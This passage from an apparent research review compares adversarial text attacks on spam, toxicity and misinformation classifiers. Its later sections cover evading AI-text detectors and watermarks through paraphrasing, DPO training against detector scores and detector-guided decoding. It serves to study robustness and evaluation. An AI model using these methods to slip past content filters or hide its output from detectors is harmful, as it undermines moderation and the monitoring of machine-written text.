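| Dataset | Task | CT-GAT | CT-GAT, words only | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Misinformation | 10.0% (93) | 1.9% (99) | 7.0% (3,967) |
| SATNews | Misinformation | 39.0% (70) | 1.5% (97) | 30.6% (5,102) |
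| Amazon-LB | Disinformation | 56.2% (55) | 19.5% (83) | 43.0% (1,625) |
| CGFake | Disinformation | 99.2% (6) | 69.3% (43) | 94.6% (401) |
| Founta | Toxic language | 99.3% (39) | 90.3% (14) | 77.0% (110) |
| Jigsaw | Toxic language | 75.2% (35) | 67.0% (41) | 40.4% (451) |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 14.8% (59) | 3.1% (59) | 2.2% (4,336) |
| Enron | Spam | 4.2% (39) | 4.0% (39) | 1.4% (2,955) |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 88.0% (19) | 53.0% (59) | 90.3% (141) |
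| FAS | Sensitive information | 86.8% (27) | 42.0% (68) | 92.4% (306) |

CT-GAT beat BERT-ATTACK on eight of the ten datasets and always used far fewer queries. On CGFake it needed about 6 queries per text, compared with about 401 for BERT-ATTACK. It lost on EDENCE and FAS, though by less than six points. On Enron it scored only 4.2%, below the 6.5% of ROCKET, an attack that inserts many repeated words and letters.

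Lv and colleagues say CT-GAT did worse in these three cases because it made smaller edits. On EDENCE, the average edit distance from the original text was 13 for CT-GAT and 25 for BERT-ATTACK. Sampling at a higher temperature would produce larger changes and more successful attacks, but also less readable text.

CT-GAT's low success rate on Enron also reflects how few queries it made. The query averages include failed attacks, since one rival that never succeeded on SpamAssassin still has an average of 264. CT-GAT failed on 96% of Enron emails and averaged 39 queries, so it must have given up after about 40. More queries might have helped a little, but every attack in the test did badly on spam.

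The test favored CT-GAT because the victim returned only labels. This doesn't weaken CT-GAT, but BERT-ATTACK relies on confidence values. The results therefore show that a trained attacker works well on new tasks with label-only access, but not how it would compare with a search that can use confidence values.

### Do more tasks help?

The central claim of *CT-GAT* is that attacks on one task help train an attacker for another. Lv and colleagues tested this by training the words-only attacker on more and more of TCAB: first Hatebase, a hate-speech dataset, then all three abuse datasets, then the sentiment datasets as well.

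| Training data | Jigsaw | Founta | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase only | 62.0% | 93.7% | 85.5% |
| All three abuse datasets | 70.5% | 94.8% | 46.8% |
| Abuse and sentiment datasets | 73.8% | 95.8% | 52.0% |

Success rose on Jigsaw and Founta but fell from 85.5% to 52.0% on tweets. Lv and colleagues still conclude that combining tasks tends to help overall. Some support comes from a simpler attack that applies a list of word replacements extracted from the same data. Its success rose on all three test sets, including from 44.9% to 55.2% on tweets.

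The first two rows of the table both use abuse data, so only the last row adds a different task. Adding sentiment data raised success by 3.3, 1.0 and 5.2 points. That agrees with the claim, but the effect is small and may be due to the larger training set rather than the new task. Hatebase supplies only about 37,000 of TCAB's 1.5 million attacks. A fair test would keep the number of pairs fixed and vary only the number of tasks.

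Performance on tweets collapsed when more abuse data was added to Hatebase. Lv and colleagues don't explain why, but their word lists show that the tweet and Hatebase classifiers relied on more of the same words (0.519) than any other pair of datasets they compared. An attacker trained only on Hatebase may have learned words that also worked on tweets, and the much larger added datasets may have diluted that learning. If so, similarity between old and new victims matters more than variety in the training data.

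### What did BART learn?

*CT-GAT* includes no results for BART without attack training, so its success rates don't show how much the attack data contributed and how much the model did. BART might have done well after tuning on ordinary paraphrases, given the same number of attempts. The comparison with BERT-ATTACK doesn't help, because that attack differs in its model, the kind of edit it makes and how it chooses candidates.

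In the same paper, 36% of the words that the words-only attacker replaced were among the 20% that mattered most to the classifier. Random choice would give 20%, so the attacker had learned something from training about where classifiers are weak, though most of the words it replaced were still outside that group.

Much of the full attacker's strength comes from changing characters. It splits words ("tru e") and swaps letters for accented or foreign ones that look similar. The words-only version did worse on every dataset, and on SATNews success dropped from 39.0% to 1.5%. On Amazon-LB, the full attacker added almost 12 grammar errors per text, while the words-only version removed one.

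Lv and colleagues also trained a model to turn adversarial texts back into the originals before they reach the victim. On CGFake, this cut the success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, from 41.7% to 1.25%, but cut that of BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, only from 94.6% to 92.75%. Character tricks therefore follow regular patterns that a model can easily learn from pairs of original and adversarial texts, whereas good word replacements depend much more on the text and the victim. The result also suggests a simple defence against much of what CT-GAT does.

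Besides a paraphraser, the study needed a control in which BART is trained on random misspellings and letter swaps that nobody had tested on a classifier. If that version did as well as CT-GAT, then CT-GAT would have learned nothing from the successful attacks in TCAB beyond how to make typos.

### Imitating human attackers

*CT-GAT* imitates attacks generated by programs. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) instead trained T5 on attacks written by people, and they included a control that *CT-GAT* lacks. They aimed to test whether adding generated attacks like the human ones to a classifier's training data helps it resist later human attacks.

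Most of the data came from ANLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses. In each of three rounds, crowd workers wrote hypotheses that fooled the current classifier. T5 was trained on about 16,900 first-round examples. In the simpler method, direct imitation, T5 receives a premise and a label and writes a new hypothesis to match. The other method, ICE, adds a small classifier that adjusts T5's internal state at every token to steer the text towards the intended label. Both methods write new text instead of altering an existing hypothesis, so their output is only loosely comparable to that of a paraphrase attack.

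The control was the same T5, trained in the same two ways on MNLI and SNLI, whose examples were not written to fool a classifier. The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy on the human attacks after training on each kind of generated data.

| Data added to the classifier's training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the human attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
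| BERT-ATTACK | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE, ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| ICE, human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Rounds 2 and 3 matter most for transfer, because people wrote them later and against other classifiers. On these rounds, learning from human attacks instead of ordinary examples added about 11 points with direct imitation and 6 to 10 with ICE. The model and method were the same, so the gain must come from the data. Part of it may come from subject matter, since the premises in the human attacks also differed from those in MNLI and SNLI.

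Training on generic attacks gave almost no protection against the later rounds, and training on TextFooler's lowered accuracy on round 1 by 20 points. Yet TextFooler's texts were the best at fooling classifiers. Sinha and colleagues labelled 100 texts from each method themselves, then measured success only on those with correct labels. Multiplying the share of texts with correct labels by the success rate on those texts gives the share of all generated texts that were correctly labelled and fooled the classifier already trained on round 1.

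| Method | Correct labels | Correctly labelled texts that fooled the classifier | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 50% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 34% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 69% |

By this measure, imitation alone therefore made a worse attacker than TextFooler, and only ICE, which also controls the label, made a better one. Imitation did add useful variety, because its texts exposed weaknesses that human attackers also exploit, while most of those exposed by word substitution were ones that human attackers don't exploit.

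With direct imitation, about 1,000 human examples were enough to raise accuracy from 32.5% to 36.5% on round 2 and from 29.4% to 36.1% on round 3. The results on hate speech were weaker. ICE raised a standard score for the classifier by only 0.02 on each later round, which is about the size of the standard error. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.

### Transfer without attack training

Texts from untrained attackers transfer too. Sultana and colleagues took the successful texts from Dynamic Deceptor, their feedback loop of prompted language models, and tested them on classifiers not used in the attack. The table below shows the results for texts that fooled GPT-4o. The last column is the product of the other two, and gives the share of all attacked texts that fooled both GPT-4o and the new classifier.

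| Dataset | Fooled GPT-4o | Of these, fooled the new classifier | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 86.3% | 44% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 99.3% | 47% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 68.5% | 51% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 72.0% | 47% |

For texts written by Llama-3-70B, the fooling rates ranged from 82% to 100%. These rates are high for an attacker with no attack training, but the samples are small (51 messages in the first row), and three things make the rates look better than they are. The new classifier for spam text messages already missed about 10% of the unaltered messages. Sultana and colleagues checked the new classifiers' accuracy only on spam, toxic comments and false claims, so a classifier that applied those labels too readily could still have scored well. The attack also sometimes removed the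 slur from a tweet, so the 100% rate on hateful tweets may partly reflect tweets that were no longer hateful.

An attack can also transfer well without a language model to propose its edits. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for synonyms that lower the confidence of four surrogate classifiers at once. It repeats the search with different weights on the surrogates, because the attacker can't know which one most resembles the victim. It first changes more words than necessary, then restores the ones that matter least. It then picks ten candidates that still look strong when some of their new words are swapped for close synonyms, on the theory that such texts depend less on the quirks of the surrogates.

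With those ten candidates as its only queries, SEP-Attack fooled a BERT classifier on 58.8% of AG News texts and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. TextFooler, run on a set of surrogates and also limited to ten queries, fooled it on 12.7% and 27.5%. Both attacks need surrogates trained on ordinary labelled data, but neither trains an attacker, so the whole improvement comes from better search. SEP-Attack's texts also fooled the larger models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news texts.

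### Q-FAKER: one text and no queries

Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, went further and gave the attacker a single attempt, with no queries beforehand. Their attacker is GPT-2 with its weights frozen. They train only a small layer of about 1,000 weights on top, which turns GPT-2 into a classifier for the victim's task. They train this layer on ordinary labelled texts from a different dataset than the victim's. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on SpamAssassin, they train the layer on Enron.

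This process uses no adversarial examples or victim responses, so GPT-2 counts here as an untrained attacker guided by a trained surrogate. CT-GAT instead trains all 406 million of BART's weights on successful attacks.

Q-FAKER keeps the first half of the original text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new token, it calculates the surrogate's loss $L$ on the correct label and adjusts GPT-2's stored internal state $h_t$ to increase it:

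$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha \frac{\nabla_{h_t} L}{\lVert \nabla_{h_t} L \rVert}$$

with a step size of $\alpha = 0.06$, repeated ten times. The adjustment pushes GPT-2 towards words that would make the surrogate wrong. To keep the text fluent, the program then mixes the adjusted probabilities $\tilde{p}$ with GPT-2's normal ones,

$$p_{\text{mix}} \propto p^{\,1-\lambda}\, \tilde{p}^{\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 0.97,$$

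and samples the next token from the mixture. The state is temporary, so GPT-2 is unchanged when the next text arrives.

ICE steers T5 in a similar way, but towards text that a classifier labels correctly. Q-FAKER steers away from the correct label, which is riskier because the easiest way to make a spam message look legitimate is to rewrite it so that it is no longer spam.

Na and colleagues compared their single attempt with CT-GAT's best of ten.

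| Dataset | Q-FAKER, one attempt | CT-GAT, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Enron | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| EDENCE | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| FAS | 43.3% | 10.0% |

CT-GAT was about 2.7 points ahead on HSOL, a hate-speech dataset that is also part of TCAB. Na and colleagues attribute this lead to CT-GAT having trained on that data.

The numbers in the CT-GAT column are surprisingly low. In the original paper, CT-GAT succeeded on 88.0% of EDENCE texts with an average of 19 queries. If each query had the same chance of success, the attack should have succeeded on about 40% of texts within ten queries. Na and colleagues retrained the attacker from the published code and got 4.1%. Either the original result is hard to reproduce or the two tests differed in some important setting, such as the sampling temperature. In both cases, the reported gap between the two attacks on EDENCE is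 probably much too large.

Much of Q-FAKER's success may come from replacing half of the text, with or without the surrogate. On Jigsaw, giving the steered probabilities more weight increased success only slightly, while keeping less of the original text increased it a good deal. On FAS, human judges labelled the altered texts correctly almost as often as the originals (82% against 84%), so the attack does more than remove the evidence for the correct label. It is harder to assume this for hate speech. Q-FAKER's versions of HSOL texts fooled Llama, Mistral and Gemma models 42% to 44% of the time, but HSOL texts average only 14 words, and a new second half can easily leave out whatever made one hateful.

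### The comparison that is still missing

Na and colleagues also ran a transfer test comparing attackers with and without attack training. They let each attack query a BERT classifier until it succeeded, then tested the resulting texts on a convolutional network (an older type of classifier) trained on different data.

| Attack | Attack training | Amazon-LB | HSOL | SpamAssassin | FAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
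| BERT-ATTACK | No | 4.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% | 33.8% |
| CT-GAT | Yes | 4.2% | 43.2% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| Q-FAKER | No | 6.4% | 49.4% | 23.5% | 64.6% |

(Q-FAKER used its own surrogate instead of the BERT classifier.)

BERT-ATTACK transferred better than CT-GAT on three of the four datasets, although Lv and colleagues had designed CT-GAT for transfer and trained it on 1.5 million attacks. This is evidence that transfer does not require attack training. It is weaker evidence on whether training helps, because the attackers use different language models and change text in different ways, and because this version of CT-GAT comes from the same retraining that gave such low figures on EDENCE.

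Attack training clearly lets a model write plausible candidates for a new victim without a surrogate or a search. CT-GAT needs no labelled data for the victim's task, unlike Q-FAKER and SEP-Attack. Using only the victim's output labels, it also reached high success rates on several unfamiliar tasks in tens of queries instead of hundreds. It is still unknown whether training raises the share of texts that transfer. In RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues compared the same attacker before and after training when they moved it from a safety classifier to chat models, but most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

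To test whether training on successful attacks teaches a paraphraser more than a style of editing, researchers could compare three copies of the same paraphraser. One would get no further training, one would train on altered texts that had failed to fool any classifier, and one would train on texts that had succeeded. Each would then write the same number of candidates for victims on tasks outside the training data, and people would check the labels. Both trained copies would learn the same style of editing, so only the difference between them would measure knowledge of what fools classifiers.

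*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* describes much of the method needed to train a model on collected attacks. A language model writes many paraphrases of each test question, and a program scores them by their effect on a target model. The best paraphrases can serve as attacks without any training. They can also be used to train the paraphrasing model, either to imitate them or, when paired with the worst ones, to prefer successful wording. However, the scoring rewards paraphrases that fool one model and leave the others unaffected, so it selects against transfer. A study of transfer would have to reward paraphrases that fool several models, then test them on a model not used in the scoring.

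## Human judgement of whether the meaning survives

Changing one digit can turn a true claim into a false one. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, give an example from a classifier that checks claims against evidence from Wikipedia. The evidence and the original claim both describe *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim to 1987, the classifier switched its answer, and the attack counted as a success. But the altered claim is false, so a classifier that accepts the original and rejects the altered version has made no mistake.

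Automatic scores rate these two texts, which differ in one character out of about 260, as almost identical. Scores that compare numerical summaries of whole texts do little better, because a summary mostly reflects the topic and general wording, and a different year barely changes it. Sultana and colleagues point out that such scores also tend to miss opposites and negations.

Automatic judges also make the opposite mistake. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording text without changing its meaning, Llama-3.3-70B gave low marks to single-character edits, although a person can still read the same message. *LBA* (2026) has GPT-4o label the altered texts and reports how often its label matches the correct one. This tests more directly whether the correct label survives the edit, but the altered text can fool GPT-4o too, so a mismatch may mean either that the correct label changed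 or that GPT-4o got it wrong.

### The BODEGA score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built a benchmark called BODEGA for attacks on misinformation detectors. It scores each altered text $x'$ against the original $x$ by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con}(x, x') \times \text{Sem}(x, x') \times \text{Char}(x, x')$$

Con is 1 if the victim's prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Sem comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Char is

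$$\text{Char}(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)},$$

where lev is the smallest number of characters to add, remove or replace to get from one text to the other, and $|x|$ is the length of the text. The 1987 claim gets a Char of about 0.996. An attack's overall score is its average over all texts, with a zero for every failure.

BLEURT sometimes fails to detect reversed meanings, although its training included contradictions. The three researchers read the 20 highest-scoring examples from each of four tasks, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against an LSTM classifier. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours, five were fact-checking claims and one was a news article. A small change does less harm in a long article because the other sentences still convey the message. Lower-scoring examples probably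 include more failures.

### Six teams and a ranking that humans reversed

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a contest that ranked six teams by BODEGA score. The teams attacked classifiers for five kinds of misinformation: biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and false statements about COVID-19. Each task had three victim models: an LSTM, a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier. The organisers had trained the RoBERTa classifier to resist BERT-ATTACK and revealed it only a week before the deadline.

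Language models proposed the new words in three entries. TextTrojaners used RoBERTa with a beam search, and Palöri used a masked language model with a search close to BERT-ATTACK's. The winner, OpenFact, combined several attacks, including CLARE and a modified BERT-ATTACK, as *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes. MMU_NLP used a large language model to find similar words, but also swapped characters. TurQUaz tried prompting Llama 3 and Mistral, but submitted a genetic algorithm that edits characters because it gave better results. SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, without using a language model. The overview doesn't describe any team training its attack, though TurQUaz suggested this as a next step.

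The organisers then had people rate 100 successful attacks per team, all against the RoBERTa victim in the fact-checking task, because small changes matter most there. Six organisers and six contestants took part. One organiser and one contestant rated each pair of texts as preserving the meaning, changing it or making no sense, and another organiser settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa for the first two raters was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so these judgements are far from clear-cut.

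The last four columns of the table are for fact-checking with the RoBERTa victim. The final column is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that preserved the meaning.

| Team, in contest order | BODEGA, all tasks | BLEURT similarity | Success | Meaning preserved | Success with meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
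| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The top two entries come last in the final column. TextTrojaners' texts had a higher BLEURT similarity than MMU_NLP's, but the raters thought that 7% of them kept their meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. The score was badly misleading on fact-checking, but this doesn't prove that OpenFact's entry was bad overall, because the contest ranking also covers four other tasks where a changed word may matter less.

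SINAI came last in the contest because its attacks often failed, and every failure scores zero. Against the RoBERTa victim, it changed the prediction on only 10% of rumours and 18% of COVID-19 posts. The human raters saw only its successes, and swapping a letter for a lookalike leaves every name, date and number readable. The raters also judged only the meaning, and the organisers point out that a real reader might distrust a post with oddly shaped letters.

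In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) explain what went wrong with their entry, TextTrojaners. Raters found that 63% of its texts had changed meaning and 30% made no sense. RoBERTa's proposals fit the context but often not the original meaning, a weakness CLARE shares. The attack uses BLEURT only to choose among texts that have already succeeded. In one text, it replaced "together" with "pants", producing "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Across all tasks, it inserted "advertisement" 488 times and "facts" 559 times in about 6,500 successful texts. It could also delete words, which probably explains much of the nonsense.

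Across all six teams, 289 of the 600 rated pairs preserved the meaning, or 48%.

### Discounting the gain from training

InCrediblAE shows how untrained attackers can go wrong. Testing whether attack training makes this better or worse requires people to rate the same attacker's texts before and after training. Roth and colleagues did this on a small scale for their paraphraser, using sentences from financial news. Three co-authors judged by majority vote whether each text would still have the same effect on a share price (negative, neutral or positive) as the original. They did not know which attacker had written it.

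The original label still applied to 59% of the trained model's examples, all of the untrained paraphraser's, and 50% of those from the strongest rival attack, the masked language model with a heavy search. Multiplying these percentages by each attack's automatic success rate gives a rough estimate of its real success rate.

| Attacker | Automatic success | Label preserved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
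| Trained, beam search | 88.1% | 59% | 52% |
| Trained, decoding method used for the human check | about 80% | 59% | 47% |
| Masked model with heavy search | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |
| Untrained, beam search | 11.3% | 100% | 11% |
| Untrained, best decoding method | 21.4% | 100% | 21% |

With the best decoding method for each, training raised automatic success by 67 points but the product by only about 31. If these figures are right, more than half of the apparent gain came from texts whose correct label had changed.

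That assumption is doubtful, because the table applies the 59% to ordinary beam search, but the raters saw texts from the version with six groups. The second row uses the success rate for that version, which lowers the estimate by five points.

The success rate counts a text if any of its 48 rewrites works, while the 59% appears to be a share of individual rewrites. Multiplying the two percentages makes sense for an attacker who picks one successful rewrite at random. An attacker who read the successful rewrites and chose a good one would do better, because the trained model found about 28 per text with beam search. If each had an independent 59% chance of keeping the label, two would give an 83% chance that at least one did.

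The rewrites weren't a random sample either. When a text had more than six successful rewrites, a program grouped similar ones and drew a few from each group, leaving roughly 6 to 12 that covered the range. Unusual kinds of rewrite were therefore overrepresented, which could have raised or lowered the 59%.

The choice of texts matters more. Roth and colleagues used 41 originals, chosen partly to balance the three labels. The trained model and the rival attack had succeeded on all 41, but the untrained paraphraser had succeeded on only 18. Its 100% therefore comes from texts that were easy to attack, while the trained model's 59% includes 23 harder ones that may have needed more drastic rewording. A fair comparison would use the trained model's figure for the same 18 texts, which the paper doesn't report. Eighteen is also such a small sample that, if each text counts as one independent trial,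 a perfect record is still compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

I still expect the conclusion that training helps would hold, because the trained model's label preservation would have to be as low as 24% for the untrained paraphraser's best result to match the trained model's.

### Other ratings on other scales

The human ratings for CT-GAT, the BART model trained on collected attacks, look better. Lv and colleagues asked five people to rate 40 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. The raters judged how much of the meaning had survived, and whether the altered text was still hateful or contained sensitive information.

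| Dataset | Meaning essentially the same | Partly preserved | Lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (toxic language) | 64.5% | 23.5% | 12.0% | 83.5% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 56.0% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 96.5% |

If these pairs are typical of CT-GAT's successes, it succeeded without changing the label on about 83% of Founta texts and 84% of FAS texts. So a trained attacker doesn't have to change the label often. Many of CT-GAT's edits split words or swap letters, which leaves the message readable. An insult can also lose some of its detail and still be an insult. But nobody rated texts from an untrained BART or BERT-ATTACK in this test, so the ratings can't show what training changed.

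Przybyła and colleagues used paired comparisons to evaluate TREPAT, which prompts a language model and splits its rewrites into small edits. Two linguists judged 350 sets, each containing an original text and two successful attacks on it, one from TREPAT and one from the best rival method. For each set, they chose the attack that better preserved the meaning. A quarter of the sets went to both linguists, who agreed 75% of the time when both expressed a preference.

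Human judges preferred TREPAT's version for preserving meaning in 64% of the choices on propaganda, 66% on fact-checking, 69% on rumours and 75% on news. For how natural the text sounded, they chose TREPAT's version only 40% of the time on fact-checking and between 51% and 59% on the other tasks. The other version nearly always came from a form of BERT-ATTACK, and neither method was trained for attacks, so these results favour whole rewrites over word replacement when there is no such training. They don't show what share of TREPAT's texts kept their meaning, because an attack can win most comparisons when the other one is worse.

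A single average rate of preserved meaning across these studies would have no clear interpretation because the studies ask different questions. One of Roth and colleagues' successful attacks shortened "from EUR 59.9 million" to "from EUR 59" in a sentence about falling sales. This would probably count as a change of meaning under InCrediblAE's rules. But an investor would still read the news as bad, so the label stays the same under Roth and colleagues' question. The result depends on the question even within one study. For the same FAS texts, the rate is 56% if the meaning must be essentially the same, 95% if partial preservation is enough, and 96.5% if only the label matters.

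### Does training succeed by bending the meaning?

On financial news, it partly did, but the rival attack changed the correct label even more often without any attack training. The three InCrediblAE entries that relied on masked language models preserved the meaning in only 7% to 14% of their successful attacks. Like the trained paraphraser, these attacks select wording that shifts the victim model's output, and changing the text's correct label is often the easiest way to do that.

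This also explains how the same checks could work so differently on the three attackers in Roth and colleagues' experiment. The untrained paraphraser rarely produces text that changes the label, so the checks have little to reject. Training and search produce many more doubtful texts, and those that the checks fail to reject count as successes. A check that works well on ordinary paraphrases may therefore be unreliable against an attacker optimised to pass it.

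The design of the reward can limit the damage. Chen and colleagues define a general reward for their attacker as

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{sem}},$$

where $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the fall in the victim's confidence, $r_{\text{sem}}$ is an automatic similarity score and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As with Kassem and Saad's reward, more damage can make up for lost meaning. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a careless rewrite that lowers confidence by 0.9 with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.70, while a careful one that lowers it by 0.3 with a similarity of 0.9 earns only 0.60. Roth and colleagues' reward would give the careless rewrite nothing, because its similarity is below their threshold of 0.8. Neither design helps with the 1987 film, which would score high on both damage and similarity.

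Catching that kind of edit requires rules suited to the task. For fact-checking, the rules could forbid changes to names, numbers, dates and negations. Fazla and colleagues suggest restricting changes in part of speech. This should remove some nonsense, but it wouldn't stop an attack from replacing one year with another or "good" with "bad".

Another option is to keep the trained model closer to the original paraphraser, whose rewrites all kept their labels in the human check. Roth and colleagues' drift penalty does this, but they used the same weight throughout, so their results don't show how much a stronger penalty would reduce the attack's success. They also suggest building human preferences into the reward. That would target the right thing, but a program would still have to predict those preferences for thousands of rewrites during training, and the attacker could learn to exploit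 its mistakes too.

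## Evidence from AI-text detection and red-team testing

Most of the victim models so far sort texts by topic, sentiment or truthfulness, and many attacks on them count as successes because they change the text's correct label. Detectors of machine-written text largely avoid this problem, because an essay written by one language model and rewritten by another is still machine-written, however much its meaning has changed. But the rewrite may be useless, since anyone passing off the essay as their own needs it to stay accurate and readable. The main concern with these attacks is therefore lost meaning and quality.

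Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine text. Others use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since models tend to choose more probable words than people do. A third kind looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that the generating model adds.

False accusations are serious, so researchers often set a detector's threshold to flag only 1% of human texts, then report the share of machine texts it catches, called the "detection rate" below. Other studies report AUROC, the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

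### A paraphraser that never saw a detector

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIPPER, a paraphraser made by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Users can set how much it changes the wording and order. The training involved no detector, so DIPPER was not trained as an attacker.

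With one paraphrase per text and the strongest settings, DIPPER cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a statistical detector, from 70.3% to 4.6% on text by GPT-2. A watermark detector's rate fell from 100% to 57.2%. By an automatic measure, 94% of the paraphrases were closer to the original than the average human paraphrase. But on answers written by GPT-3.5, the attack cut the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier only from 40.5% to 38.1%.

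Krishna and colleagues also tested a defence that relies on paraphrases keeping the meaning of the original. The company running the language model stores everything the model writes and searches this database for close matches to the text being checked. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught 97% of paraphrases of book-like text and 80% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text.

Ordinary paraphrasing can also make detection easier. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small instruction-following model made ChatGPT's text more detectable, apparently because the rewriting added that model's stylistic patterns to ChatGPT's.

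### Training against detector scores

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained Llama 2 to write text that detectors miss from the start, so there is no original to alter. The model writes two continuations $y$ of the same opening words $x$, and a detector scores both. The more human-looking one becomes the preferred text $y_w$ and the other becomes $y_l$. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the weights to reduce

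$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $\rho$ is the original and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original.

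The table shows AUROC for the same model before training and after training against three different detectors.

| Detector used for testing | Before | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against DetectGPT | Trained against log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (classifier) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa-base (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Log probability (statistical) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
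| DetectGPT (statistical) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| DetectLLM (statistical) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Training clearly worked against the detector used in training, but the gains carried over to only some other detectors. The model trained against RoBERTa-large did better against the other RoBERTa classifier but no better against DetectGPT. It also lowered the AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector, from 0.99 to 0.69. Nicks and colleagues point out that Originality uses a similar classifier.

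They also trained a chat model on creative writing with Originality's scores. Originality's detection rate fell from 89% to 32% after one round of training and to 23% after a second.

Text quality fell only modestly when $\beta$ kept the model close to the original. People preferred the original Llama 2's text to that of a version trained to evade the Originality detector 61% of the time. Another version, trained with a looser $\beta$, cut RoBERTa-large's AUROC to 0.28, but GPT-4 chose that version's text over the original model's only 41% of the time.

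In the same study, RoBERTa-large detected DIPPER's paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the unaltered text and 0.62 for the trained model's paraphrases. DIPPER therefore made the text easier for this detector to identify, though it had worked very well against DetectGPT. GPT-4 rated DIPPER's and the trained model's paraphrases about equally fluent.

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) also used DPO to shift the writing style of Llama and Gemma models. Detector performance fell by an average of 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text.

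### Letting a detector choose each word

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a detector to guide a paraphraser without training the paraphraser. They prompted Llama 3 8B to rephrase a text. At each step, the program takes up to 50 likely next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and has the guiding detector score the results. It keeps the token that makes the text look most human to the detector. The finished text then goes to other detectors, so the guiding detector serves as a surrogate for them during the search.

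The table gives detection rates with RoBERTa-large as the guide.

| Detector | Original text | Simple paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR (classifier) | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |
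| Fast-DetectGPT (statistical) | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR (statistical) | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

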